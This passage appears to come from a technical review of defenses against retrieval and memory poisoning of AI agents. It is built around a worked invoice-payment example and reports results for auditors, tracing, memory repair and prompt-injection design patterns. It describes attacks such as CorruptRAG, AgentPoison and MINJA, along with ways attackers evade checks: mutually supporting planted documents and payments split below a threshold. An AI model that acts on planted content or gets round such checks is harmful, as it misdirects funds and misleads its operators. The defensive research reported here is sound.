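This example uses the five Norling documents again and, for simplicity, sets I to 0.88 for every claim. If one document is poisoned, none of the other four agree with it, so its claim has an R of 0.88 and the auditor rejects it. Each genuine claim is supported by three of the other four documents and has an R of 0.22. If three documents are poisoned, each false claim is supported by two of the other four and has an R of 0.44, so the auditor accepts the attacker's account number. Each true claim is supported by only one and has an R of 0.66, so the auditor rejects the real account number.

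The main experiment used 50 questions from each of five sets. On average, attacks succeeded 27.5 percent of the time without a defense, 14.3 percent with RobustRAG and 2.1 percent with Cordon-MAS. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the rate with Cordon-MAS was 2.0 percent.

A second sample of 98 questions from SciFact gave a very different result. Attacks succeeded on 65.3 percent of the questions without a defense and 46.9 percent with the same auditor, which accepted nearly all the planted claims. Yu and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the sample, which happened to contain more groups of planted documents that supported one another. When they had the auditor also judge each claim's plausibility using the model's existing knowledge, it accepted 34.9 percent of the planted claims, and attacks succeeded on 26.5 percent of the questions.

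The 26.5 percent figure is probably a better guide than the 2.0 percent, because the sample was larger and a serious attacker would make the planted documents agree with each other. A test of CorruptRAG, an attack that presents false claims as recent corrections of an older view, supports this. With five such documents per question, attacks on SciFact succeeded 62 percent of the time without a defense and 60 percent with the original auditor, so checking the documents against each other barely helped. The plausibility check lowered the rate to 26 percent.

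A plausibility check can only use what the model learned in training. It may catch a medical claim that contradicts decades of research, but it has no basis for rating one account number less plausible than another. TRIS's consistency filter has the same limitation. In a test with ten questions about events after the model's training, it returned no judgment on any of them and let every document through. For private facts, agreement among documents helps only if they have independent origins, and the text alone can't show whether they do. Yu and colleagues recommend adding outside evidence, such as provenance records, information about a source's authority or a verified database.

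### False alarms and cost

If Norling really does change banks, the firm will have one new document with the right number and four old ones with the wrong number. Under RobustRAG, the old documents would outvote the new one four to one, and Cordon-MAS's formula would give the new document the same score as a planted page. A clinical trial that overturns earlier ones, a minority view among historians and a fact that only one archive records can all look like anomalies for the same reason. Corrections are especially hard to handle because CorruptRAG imitates them. A filter strict enough to stop it may also discard real corrections, but if the filter makes an exception for genuine updates, an attacker could forge one.

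Few of the experiments measure this directly, since their clean documents mostly agree with the accepted answers. The limited evidence suggests that the filters discard many documents. In the test with reworded openings on Natural Questions, TRIS's clustering filter removed about 17 of 50 documents per question. Only about 2.5 of those were planted, so it also removed roughly a third of the clean ones. This does little harm when dozens of pages repeat the same fact, but the filter could easily remove the only page that mentions a small supplier. On HotpotQA, where an answer depends on several documents, the share of correct answers under TRIS stayed 16 points below the level without an attack.

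Cordon-MAS refuses to answer when it has too little accepted evidence. With no attack, it answered 60 percent of questions and got about 49 percent of all questions right, compared with about 53 percent for the undefended system. The undefended system got slightly more right, but it answered the other 47 percent wrongly without warning. An invoice agent that passed four in ten payments to an accountant would save less work than the firm had hoped, but this would be better than paying fraudulent invoices.

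The methods differ in how much time and computing they add. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG, and Cordon-MAS's computing cost was 2.8 times as high. The evaluation agent added nearly 15 seconds per answer, and TRIS's consistency filter added 16 to 19 seconds. Such delays would be unacceptable for a public search engine, but they hardly matter for an agent that pays 60 invoices a month, since 19 seconds per invoice adds up to 19 minutes.

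### Finding the document after a wrong answer

If a false entry gets past every check, the firm may still learn of it when Norling asks where its money is. Finding the entry is then easier in one respect, because the investigators know which request went wrong and what the agent did.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes RAGForensics, which repeats the search for the reported question, removes the texts responsible for the wrong answer, and searches again until the top results contain no poisoned texts. It keeps searching because removing five planted texts may bring up a sixth. According to Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) in *Who Taught the Lie?*, RAGForensics relies on an obvious match between the planted text and the wrong answer, and fails when the attacker disguises the connection.

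Their own method, RAGOrigin, limits the search by ranking the stored texts by similarity to the reported question and dividing the ranking into batches the size of a normal search result. It has the model answer from each batch separately and stops once enough batches no longer produce the wrong answer. It then scores every text examined on how similar it is to the question in the search engine's embeddings, how well it matches the question in meaning, and how much it influences the wrong answer. It averages the three scores and uses the result to split the texts into two groups, so investigators needn't know how many texts the attacker planted. Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on seven datasets, one with 16.7 million texts, and against 15 attacks. They report that it found the planted texts more accurately than eight other methods, including under three attacks designed to evade it.

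Deleting a whole text can destroy useful information. Norling's page, for example, also contains its postal address and delivery terms, and only the account number is wrong. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes RAGCharacter, a system that tries to find the exact passage behind a wrong answer. It logs the text given to the model for each answer. After a complaint, it hides one suspicious passage at a time, runs the model again and checks whether the wrong answer disappears. In tests across two question sets, five kinds of attack and six models, RAGCharacter had the best overall balance between finding the planted words and not flagging harmless ones, of the methods compared.

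Hiding passages one at a time could miss poisoned documents that support each other. If three documents give the contractor's number, the agent may still pay him when any one of them is hidden, so investigators would also have to hide passages in groups. The method also depends on having a log of the retrieved text. If the firm logged only the names of the retrieved pages, and somebody has corrected Norling's page since the payment, a rerun would use the corrected text and the mistake would not recur.

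Tracing finds poisoned text only after it has caused a wrong answer that somebody noticed. Both RAGOrigin and RAGCharacter also assume that the people who report mistakes are honest. A dishonest supplier could report a correct payment as wrong to get the firm to delete the genuine account number. The firm should therefore call Norling, on a phone number it already had, to confirm which account is right before changing the page.

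## Auditing an agent's memory

An auditor can compare Norling's page with a signed copy or phone the supplier. An agent's own notes are harder to check because there is often no original to compare them with. The agent wrote each note in its own words after reading something it may not have kept, and may have merged or reworded the note since. As Ouyang and Hou point out, a summary of a malicious document can be genuine, and without provenance labels nothing in its text distinguishes it from a harmless one.

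Memory can also lose the detail that made an entry harmless. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) describes an attacker who puts a temporary payment procedure, valid until June 30, into a supplier's onboarding document. The agent saves the payment details but not the date, so on July 13 it pays an invoice to an account no longer in use. An auditor who read the saved note that morning would have seen an ordinary supplier preference.

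Many systems make it hard to reconstruct how an agent's memory changed. According to *ChronoMem* (2026), agents usually either add to their memory or overwrite it, so a bad update is hard to trace or undo. Munirathinam (2026) notes in *memorywire* that an outside program can't delete a single record it has added to the memory system Cognee, because Cognee doesn't give the program the record's internal number. Memories are also private. An assistant may keep notes about an employee's salary or illness that an auditor has no right to read, and colleagues won't come across mistakes in them as they might on a wiki page.

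### Checks while the agent works

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that most work on defenses focuses on the point when an agent retrieves its memories. A simple defense at this stage is an auditor model, a second language model that reads the retrieved memories, removes anything manipulative or illogical, and passes on the rest. A filter that reads one record at a time can miss records that are harmful only in combination or in a particular situation.

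Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, therefore compare the reasoning that different memories lead to. Suppose a 9,000-euro invoice arrives and the search returns four records of earlier payments. The model reasons about the invoice four times, each time with only one of the records, and the software reduces each line of reasoning to a short chain of steps. A judge model writes a consensus plan from the four chains and then decides whether each chain agrees with it. If three records lead to asking a person and one leads to paying at once, A-MemGuard withholds the fourth record from the agent. In symbols, it keeps the memories

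M_val = {m_i in M_r : S(ρ_i, P) ≤ τ}

where M_r is the set of retrieved memories, ρ_i the chain that memory m_i leads to, P the set of all the chains, S a measure of how far a chain departs from the others, and τ a threshold. In the main version, the judge's yes or no takes the place of S and τ. When Wei and colleagues calculated S from embeddings instead, the attack still succeeded in at least 72 percent of cases at every threshold they tried.

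A-MemGuard also saves each rejected chain as a "lesson" in a separate store. Before the agent acts, the software searches this store for chains that resemble the agent's plan. If it finds one, the agent reconsiders. This is meant to stop attacks such as MINJA, in which an agent copies its own earlier mistakes. But if the judge wrongly rejects a sound chain, the lesson could steer the agent away from correct behavior later.

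Wei and colleagues tested A-MemGuard with GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model. Without a defense, AgentPoison caused the final harm in every case on the health-records agent. With A-MemGuard, poisoned records reached the agent in only about 2 percent of cases, but final harm still occurred in 6 to 36 percent, depending on the models. The cut of "over 95%" in the abstract of *A-MemGuard* therefore describes retrieval on this agent better than harm. With the auditor model instead, final harm was 100 percent in three of four combinations and 72 percent in the other. Nearly all of these percentages are multiples of 1/47, so there were probably only 47 test cases.

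The results for yes-or-no questions are weak evidence of how well the defense works. In three of the four combinations, the undefended agent's attack success rate was within about one percentage point of its ordinary error rate, so the attack may have done nothing. The MINJA test is more informative. With GPT-4o-mini, the auditor model reduced MINJA's success rate from 67 to 57 percent, and A-MemGuard reduced it to 26 percent.

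The method changed accuracy on ordinary health-records requests by between −12 and +1 percentage points. With it, the agent used about 7,800 tokens instead of 3,600, though the auditor model used slightly more.

A consensus also requires several memories, most of them genuine. Final harm was 42 percent when the health-records agent retrieved two memories, 36 percent with four, and 4 percent with eight. With only one memory, there is nothing to compare, and the adapted version of A-MemGuard in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check. The invoice agent could easily have only one note about a supplier that the firm took on last week. If an attacker wrote most of the retrieved memories, the judge may reject the genuine one.

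### The same checks on newer models

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) reran both checks in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* to compare them with their own method, DREAM. The table shows the share of cases in which the attack reached its final goal.

| Attack and task | Model | No defense (%) | Auditor model (%) | A-MemGuard (%) | DREAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, health records (eICU) | GPT-5.4-mini | 100.0 | 100.0 | 65.2 | 2.1 |
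| AgentPoison, health records (eICU) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.5 | 47.1 | 11.8 | 3.7 |
| AgentPoison, health records (MIMIC-III) | GPT-5.4-mini | 100.0 | 37.6 | 12.1 | 0.0 |
| AgentPoison, health records (MIMIC-III) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| AgentPoison, yes-or-no questions | GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0 | 21.5 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| AgentPoison, yes-or-no questions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0 | 65.5 | 62.0 | 3.5 |
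| MINJA, health records (eICU) | GPT-5.4-mini | 90.7 | 72.7 | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| MINJA, health records (eICU) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.5 | 100.0 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| MINJA, health records (MIMIC-III) | GPT-5.4-mini | 63.4 | 65.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MINJA, health records (MIMIC-III) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.7 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MINJA, yes-or-no questions | GPT-5.4-mini | 90.8 | 0.0 | 68.6 | 12.0 |
| MINJA, yes-or-no questions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.6 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 2.8 |

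A-MemGuard did better than the auditor model in ten of the twelve rows, but neither was reliable. The auditor model's results ranged from 0 to 100 percent. With A-MemGuard in place, AgentPoison still succeeded 62 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions with Claude Haiku, but only 1.5 percent of the time when Liu and colleagues used a different embedding model for the search. A firm could not predict from these results how well either check would work on its own agent.

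The sizes of the drops are also uncertain. On the eICU records, the undefended rates for Claude Haiku are multiples of 1/24 and the defended rates are multiples of 1/187, which suggests that Liu and colleagues tested the undefended agent on far fewer cases.

DREAM reduces the influence of suspicious memories without deleting them. It gives each memory a weight w between 0 and 1 and ranks memories by

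w × (cosine similarity to the request)

A planted memory with a similarity of 0.96 and a weight of 0.1 scores 0.096, so almost any related memory will rank above it. To set the weights, DREAM adds a little random noise to each embedding and measures how stable the memory's place among the others is. It flags any memory whose stability is more than 0.8 standard deviations below average and lowers its weight over repeated rounds. Memories that have often helped the agent succeed lose weight more slowly.

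If the scores followed a bell curve, about a fifth of the memories in a clean store would fall below that line. Accuracy on ordinary requests still rose in every combination in the table. DREAM was also faster, taking 178 seconds for ten requests, compared with 214 for the auditor model and about 380 for A-MemGuard. But Liu and colleagues used different settings for different tasks, and accuracy on the yes-or-no questions was sensitive to them. The method would also probably miss a wrong account number, since two notes that differ by one digit have nearly the same embedding.

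### Replaying the event without one memory

An audit that starts after something has gone wrong can focus on explaining that event. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) scores each memory on how much it contributed to the harm and how strongly it contradicts similar memories, then deletes the memories with the highest combined scores.

Let q be the request that ended badly and y the agent's response. A harm score h is 1 if a response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The auditor removes one memory m from the store, repeats the search and runs the agent again, which gives a new response y_−m. The influence of m on the harm is

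I(m) = h(q, y) − h(q, y_−m)

If there are several harmful events, MemAudit adds up the values. The contradiction score covers the whole store, including memories that the search didn't return:

C(m) = sum over neighbors n of w(m, n) × sim(m, n)

Here the neighbors are memories on similar subjects, sim is their similarity to m, and w measures how strongly a language model trained to recognize contradictions thinks the two texts conflict. MemAudit rescales both scores (marked here with a prime) and combines them:

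D(m) = α × I′(m) + (1 − α) × C′(m)

with α = 0.6. It ranks the memories by D, deletes those at the top and runs the same tasks again. It makes no deletions until it has scored every event, so the order of the events can't affect the ranking.

Suppose the invoice agent has paid Norling 9,000 euros without asking anyone. Its search had returned five notes, one of which falsely says that the finance director has approved all of Norling's invoices in advance. The auditor replays the request five times in a sandbox, leaving out a different note each time. Without the false note, the agent asks a person, so that note's influence is 1 − 0 = 1. When the auditor leaves out any other note, the agent still pays, so each of those has an influence of 1 − 1 = 0.

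The contradiction score is also highest for the false note. Suppose three genuine notes in the store record that the director approves each large Norling invoice separately. If each has a similarity of 0.8 to the false note and a contradiction weight of 0.9, the false note scores 3 × 0.72 = 2.16 and each genuine note scores 0.72. Dividing by the largest value gives 1 and 0.33. The combined scores are 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1 for the false note and 0.4 × 0.33 = 0.13 for each genuine one.

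### When two entries each suffice

Now suppose there is another false note, which the agent wrote after an earlier payment. It says that Norling's large invoices need no further approval. Either false note is enough to make the agent pay. If the auditor replays the event without one of them, the agent still pays because of the other. Removing one memory at a time therefore gives both an influence of zero, the same as the harmless notes, and the auditor misses them.

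The contradiction score can still help. Each false note conflicts with the three genuine ones and scores 2.16, while each genuine note conflicts with the two false ones and scores 1.44. The combined scores are 0.4 for the false notes and 0.27 for the genuine ones. If MemAudit deletes the two memories with the highest combined scores, the agent will ask for approval again.

But this depends on the genuine notes outnumbering the false ones. If there were only one genuine note, it would conflict with both false notes and score 1.44, while each false note would score 0.72. MemAudit would then delete the genuine note first.

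The auditor could also remove notes in pairs. Gao and colleagues define an interaction score for two memories i and j,

Ω_ij = Δ_i + Δ_j − Δ_ij

where Δ is the change in the response after removing memory i, memory j or both. For the two false notes, Ω is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. If the harm had required both notes together, removing either would have prevented it, and Ω would be 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Gao and colleagues look for positive values, the sign of an attack split across entries, but an auditor should look for negative ones too. The drawback is the number of replays. Five notes form 10 pairs, and 20 notes form 190. Three notes that each suffice would defeat the method anyway.

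### MemAudit's results

Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit against MINJA on two tasks. In question answering, the attack makes the agent shift its answer to a wrong letter whenever a question mentions food. In online shopping, it makes the agent buy a particular company's product when the user wants a toothbrush. Poisoned records made up 20 percent of the memory in question answering and 15 percent in shopping. The table gives attack success rates before and after each method deleted memories.

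| Task and model | Before (%) | Random deletion (%) | Replay only (%) | Contradiction only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0 | 74.0 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0 | 49.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0 | 70.0 | 28.0 | 49.0 | 10.0 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 | 48.3 | 47.2 | 0.0 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0 | 82.2 | 46.1 | 45.0 | 0.0 |
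| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0 | 77.7 | 45.6 | 50.0 | 0.0 |

One other baseline deleted the memories that the agent retrieved most often, and another deleted those that most contradicted their neighbors. Success rates under these baselines were between 52 and 79 percent. Combining replay with the contradiction score clearly works better than using either alone, perhaps because replay misses redundant entries and the contradiction score catches some of them.

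The zeros deserve some suspicion, though, because they appear only when the weight α is 0.6. At 0.4 and 0.8, the attacks still succeeded 19 to 40 percent of the time. Tan and colleagues chose α using the same tasks on which they report results. They average over ten runs but give no error bars and don't state the number of episodes. The shopping rates before the audit are multiples of 1/30, so there may have been only 30 episodes. For DeepSeek on questions with 20 percent poison, they report an attack success rate of 10 percent in one place and zero in another. They also don't report how many genuine memories the audit deleted. The models are all old, although replay doesn't depend on a particular model.

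MemAudit stops working when too much of the memory is poisoned. In question answering, the attack success rate after the audit was zero for all three models at lower shares of poison, but 40 to 70 percent when poisoned records made up 25 percent of the memory, and 90 to 100 percent when they made up half. In shopping tasks, it rose from zero at 15 percent poison to at least 80 percent at 24 percent. Tan and colleagues explain that when there are many poisoned records, removing one changes little, and the records agree with one another.

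A real firm could run into this limit even though 15 or 20 percent is a very high share for a whole store. If the invoice agent had 2,000 notes, 300 or 400 would have to be false. But both scores depend mostly on memories about the same subject, and three false notes could be most of what the agent knows about Norling while making up only 0.15 percent of the store.

Metadata may help an auditor when the content of the entries doesn't. Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that coordinated attacks show up in metadata. For example, an auditor could look for a dozen notes that all came from one supplier's invoices on the same afternoon.

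An outside test of a similar audit gave much weaker results. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapted MemAudit to 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support, using GPT-4o. The adapted audit removed 31.1 percent of the faulty memories and kept 98 percent of the good ones, and the agent then gave the right answer in 32.0 percent of cases. This doesn't refute the original result, because the test didn't use the original software and its faulty memories included outdated notes, notes about the wrong user and bad summaries as well as poisoned ones. Still, 128 of the 150 cases had only one faulty memory, the situation in which replay should work best.

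### What the firm needs before anything goes wrong

Like the methods for tracing poisoned documents, such an audit can start only after someone notices the harm, which may never happen if an agent quietly forwards invoices. Someone also has to define the harm precisely enough for software to detect it. In the experiments, Tan and colleagues used the attacker's exact goal, such as buying the target product, but an investigator often knows only that something went wrong.

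The auditor then needs to know which memories the agent retrieved. If the log doesn't record this, MemAudit can repeat the search, but the result is reliable only if the store hasn't changed since. The invoice agent's log should therefore keep the request, the full text of the retrieved notes, the tool calls and the model version.

Replay also requires a copy of the agent that can repeat the task without paying Norling again, such as one running in the sandbox from a red-team exercise. A model's responses vary, so a single replay per memory can mislead. Suppose the agent pays wrongly in 80 percent of runs while the false note is present. When the auditor leaves out a harmless note instead, the agent still has a 20 percent chance of paying correctly, which would make that note look like the cause. With four harmless notes, the chance that at least one looks like the cause is 1 − 0.8^4, or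 about 59 percent. The auditor should replay the task several times without each note and compare how often the agent pays wrongly.

### Repairing the memory

Deleting the false note may not be enough, because the agent may have based other notes on it. MemoryDojo found such notes in many later sessions. To trace them, Wang and colleagues log which memories supported each claim, plan, action and new memory. Once the auditor has identified a faulty memory, their method follows these links forward from it, sets aside whatever has no independent support, and reruns only the steps needed for a correct answer.

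On the 150 cases, the method produced a correct answer 85.3 percent of the time, compared with 77.3 percent when a language model decided what to repair. Erasing the whole memory worked in only 40.7 percent of cases, because the agent often needed true information that was erased too. But when Wang and colleagues repeated the last request with the repaired memory, 26.6 percent of the method's successful repairs failed again, compared with 12.1 percent of the language model's. Rerunning nearly every step lowered the figure to 7.1 percent but took about four times as many model calls. The test also provides little evidence about how the method handles copies, because it did not set aside a derived memory in any of the 150 cases. It kept 141 of the 143 it examined because they had independent support.

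Other systems build repair into the memory itself. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes MemTX, which repairs the records derived from a belief when the agent withdraws it, and presents Tether, which stores the reasons for each memory so that the memory can be withdrawn when those reasons no longer hold. *ChronoMem* keeps snapshots and version histories, so a firm could return the agent's memory to its state before the bad invoice arrived. Tan and colleagues suggest such a rollback when poison is too dense for their audit. The rollback would also erase everything genuine the agent had learned since. Rolling back only one entry would preserve the rest but could leave copies of that entry behind.

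If the software recorded where each entry came from, the firm can delete everything from one source. Munirathinam planted 30 malicious entries in a memory store and scored seven ways of cleaning it by

RC = H(E, U) × R

Munirathinam's test of methods for cleaning an agent's memory measures the share of bad entries removed (E), the share of useful entries kept (U), and resistance to the bad content coming back (R). H is the harmonic mean of E and U, 2EU/(E + U), so a method scores zero if it does nothing (E = 0) or wipes the whole store (U = 0). Deleting by source scored highest, at 0.64, while filters that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036. No automatic method could deal with a bad instruction inside an otherwise genuine note without also wiping good entries. Munirathinam's own tool sets such notes aside for a person to read. He built both the tool and the test, so someone else needs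 to confirm the ranking.

Asking the agent to clean up its own memory is less dependable. Chen, Xie and colleagues tested this in 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. In 56.1 percent of the poisoned cases, the agent removed or corrected the bad content and kept every memory it was supposed to keep. Changing only the memory system changed that rate by up to 41 percentage points.

Only 27 of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* include a way to roll back memory. *From Agent Traces to Trust* recommends that software record why it deleted a memory, what evidence showed the memory to be wrong, and which claims and actions had depended on it. With this record, the firm could find the other invoices that the agent paid because of the false note. The firm would still have to ask the bank for the money back, because a rollback repairs only the agent's own records, as Wang and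 colleagues point out.

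## Deciding whether to act on unverified content

An invoice may fall due before anyone has checked the supplier's page, or when the last check is too old to rely on. The agent can act on the content anyway, look for independent confirmation, ask a person, take a reversible step, or decline to pay. A reversible step would be to schedule the transfer for Friday and tell the accountant today, so that she has time to cancel it. If the agent declines, an honest supplier goes unpaid and may charge a late fee.

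### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule is to check when the probability of an error, p, times the loss it would cause, L, exceeds the cost of checking, c:

p × L > c

Suppose one stored account number in a thousand is false, money sent to a wrong account cannot be recovered, and a phone call to the supplier takes 5 dollars' worth of an employee's time. For a 20,000-dollar invoice, the expected loss is 0.001 × 20,000 = 20 dollars, so the call is worth making. For a 500-dollar invoice, the expected loss is 50 cents, so the agent should pay without calling. The break-even invoice is the cost of the call divided by the probability of a false number, or 5 / 0.001 = 5,000 dollars.

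Under this rule, whether an agent should check an entry depends on the action as well as the entry. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shipping address that an agent stored sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably use it unchecked to send printed documents but should confirm it before sending something valuable. A score for how reliable the address looks would be the same in both cases.

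The simple rule assumes that the check is always right. Suppose it is wrong one time in ten, and declining to pay costs the firm 50 dollars. False account numbers are so rare that most warnings are false alarms, and the chance that a number is false after a warning is only about 0.9 percent. On a 5,000-dollar invoice, the expected loss from paying is about 45 dollars, less than the cost of declining. Wang and colleagues point out that a check has value only if it can change what the agent does. This check is worthless because the agent would pay with or without a warning.

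By their formulas, this unreliable check becomes worthwhile at about 11,200 dollars. Above about 400,000 dollars, the agent should decline without checking, because the cost of the check plus the risk that remains after a reassuring answer outweighs the 50 dollars. In practice, the firm would look for a better check.

Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into a program that examines each action before an agent carries it out. On simulated tasks in which some of the agent's memories had become outdated or misleading, the program spent 33.9 percent less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information. By the study's main measure, neither approved a harmful action. But the program allowed only 44 percent of the proposed actions, and the fixed policy allowed 39 percent.

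### An attacker who knows the threshold

A fixed threshold works against honest mistakes, which don't adapt to it. An attacker who wants 20,000 dollars and knows about the threshold can send forty invoices for 500 dollars each. The expected loss on each one is 50 cents, so the agent never calls anybody and the attacker gets the full amount.

All forty payments depend on one account number, so they are either all right or all wrong, and one phone call would settle which. The firm should therefore treat them as a single risk and compare the cost of the call with the expected loss on everything it is likely to send to the account. That expected loss is again 20 dollars.

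One in a thousand is also too low for a recently changed number, because it is an average over all the stored account numbers, most of which have not changed in years. If one notice of new bank details in fifty is fraudulent, the break-even point for a recently changed number is only 250 dollars. It would be simpler to call about every new or changed account number before the first payment, whatever the amount.

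An attacker could respond by using several accounts, so the firm also needs to limit the total it sends to recently added accounts. *Trident* (2026), which presents a security system for agents, gives split payments as a reason for rules that take earlier tool calls into account. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) similarly points out that a person asked to approve an action may need information that isn't in the action itself. For example, an employee who sees only one request for 500 dollars can't tell that it is one of forty.

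Random checks also help, because the attacker can't predict which payments will be checked. If a person checks one payment in ten, the chance that forty false invoices all go unchecked is 0.9^40, or about 1.5 percent. But an average of about nine payments would go out before the first check, so the firm would still lose about 4,500 dollars.

### Ten pages copied from one

An agent that looks for confirmation might find ten pages with the same account number. How much evidence they add depends on where each page's writer got the number.

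Suppose there are two candidate numbers, the agent has no other reason to prefer either, and a page is right nine times in ten. One page makes the odds 9 to 1 in favor of its number. If ten people each asked Norling separately and published pages giving the same number, the odds are 9^10 to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. If nine of them copied the tenth person's page instead, the odds are still 9 to 1, because the copies would have matched it whether it was right or wrong.

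False reports do spread when sources copy each other. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues) mentions the premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines. *Data Fusion* (2015) describes how to detect copying from shared mistakes. Accurate sources agree because they are accurate, but two sources that share many false values probably didn't arrive at them independently. If two supplier directories misspell the same ten street names, one probably copied the other. The method is less useful for checking a single account number, because there is no pattern of errors to compare.

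Language models are not good at recognizing when reports share a source. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested models that judge whether news reports are true. One model accepted 67 percent of reworded false stories. Asking whether each report added new names or quotations reduced that to between 14 and 41 percent, depending on the setting. But this question identified only 17 percent of the ordinary news reports that derived from a common source, and an attacker can get around it by inventing details. Missing one copy in ten can make a single source look like two.

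A record of where each page came from is more dependable. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) describes systems that keep only one text from each group with a common origin. The same caution applies to asking other agents. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that three agents that share a model, a document collection or a tool may provide much less information than their number suggests. If all three search the same company wiki, they may all repeat what the contractor wrote there. Methods that let documents vote, or compare them as Cordon-MAS does, have the same weakness.

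A practical test of independence is whether the person who could have planted the first statement could also have controlled the second. The phone number on Norling's page isn't independent, because the contractor can edit that too. A phone number in a contract is independent if the firm signed the contract before he arrived and he can't alter it.

### Limiting what untrusted text may decide

Developers can also design an agent so that less depends on the text it reads. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that restrict an agent in different ways:

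- In the action-selector pattern, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.
- In plan-then-execute, the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside content.
- In map-reduce, a separate model reads each document and may return only something limited, such as whether the file is an invoice.
- In the dual LLM pattern, a privileged model plans and calls tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text. The privileged model can pass on the results by name, as variables, without seeing what they contain.
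- In code-then-execute, the privileged model writes a whole program, which may send untrusted text to a quarantined model.
- In context minimization, the software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer, which protects against hostile text in the prompt itself.

The best-known system of the code-then-execute kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in March 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, explains how it works. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. For an invoice, the plan might have three steps:

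1. Have the quarantined model extract the supplier's name and the amount from the invoice.
2. Look up that supplier's page.
3. Pay the amount to the account number on the page.

An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out these steps. It labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy and allows or denies the call. The firm's policy could allow an account number to come from a supplier page but never from an invoice.

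The labels follow the rules of information-flow control, an older method in computer security. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write the basic rule as

ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y

where z is a value derived from x and y, ℓ is a value's label, and ⊔ combines two labels into one at least as restrictive as either. Integrity labels work much like MemLineage's trust levels, so anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. With labels for confidentiality, only people who may read both x and y may read z. If finance and legal may read the Norling contract, and finance and sales may read a price list, only finance may read a summary of the two.

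### The cost in completed tasks

These restrictions also block legitimate tasks. Kolluri and colleagues report that defenses of this kind have reduced the share of tasks completed on AgentDojo by up to 30 percent. The loss is much greater when the agent has to read something before it can know what to do. For example, an agent told to "take care of what the caterer's email asks for" can't make a detailed plan until it has read the email.

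*Trident* introduces ReplanInject, a benchmark for such requests. In 43 of its 45 tasks, part of the plan is left to outside content. Among the systems compared, FIDES labels data and hides untrusted values from the planning model, and one version can ask a person to approve a call that breaks the policy. Progent has a model write rules for the task and update them as results arrive. The table shows results with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For systems that ask for approval, the last column assumes that the user grants every request.

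| Defense | AgentDojo tasks completed under attack (%) | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack (%) | ReplanInject attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8 | 58.9 | 12.9 |
| CaMeL | 50.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| FIDES | 39.1 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| FIDES with approvals | 83.9 | 75.2 | 6.0 |
| Progent | 85.1 | 55.7 | 7.0 |
| Trident | 82.4 | 64.4 | 3.4 |

Sonnet 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack even without a defense. The researchers avoided the newest models, which developers train to resist such attacks. With GPT-4.1 and no defense, 68.1 percent of the ReplanInject attacks succeeded, while none succeeded against CaMeL.

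Trident's developers designed ReplanInject themselves, and its tasks are the kind CaMeL handles worst. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, its policy denied a harmless call because the call depended on untrusted data. Processing ordinary invoices is easier because the steps are the same every time, so the AgentDojo figures are probably a better guide for the invoice agent.

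Trident gets more done by letting the planning model ask limited questions about the untrusted text. Each answer uses up part of a budget, measured in bits. A yes or no costs 1 bit, and choosing among three known suppliers costs log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A second budget covers signals such as a failed tool call. If the budgets are β and σ bits, and everything except the attacker's text stays the same, the attacker can choose among at most

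2^(β+σ)

courses of action. With β = 3 and σ = 2, that is 32. But a typical ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits of the first kind and 5 to 10 of the second, and even 24 bits allow nearly 17 million possibilities. The budgets were set too high to stop anything in the main tests, so the results in the table came from hiding the text, restricting the tool calls and asking the user.

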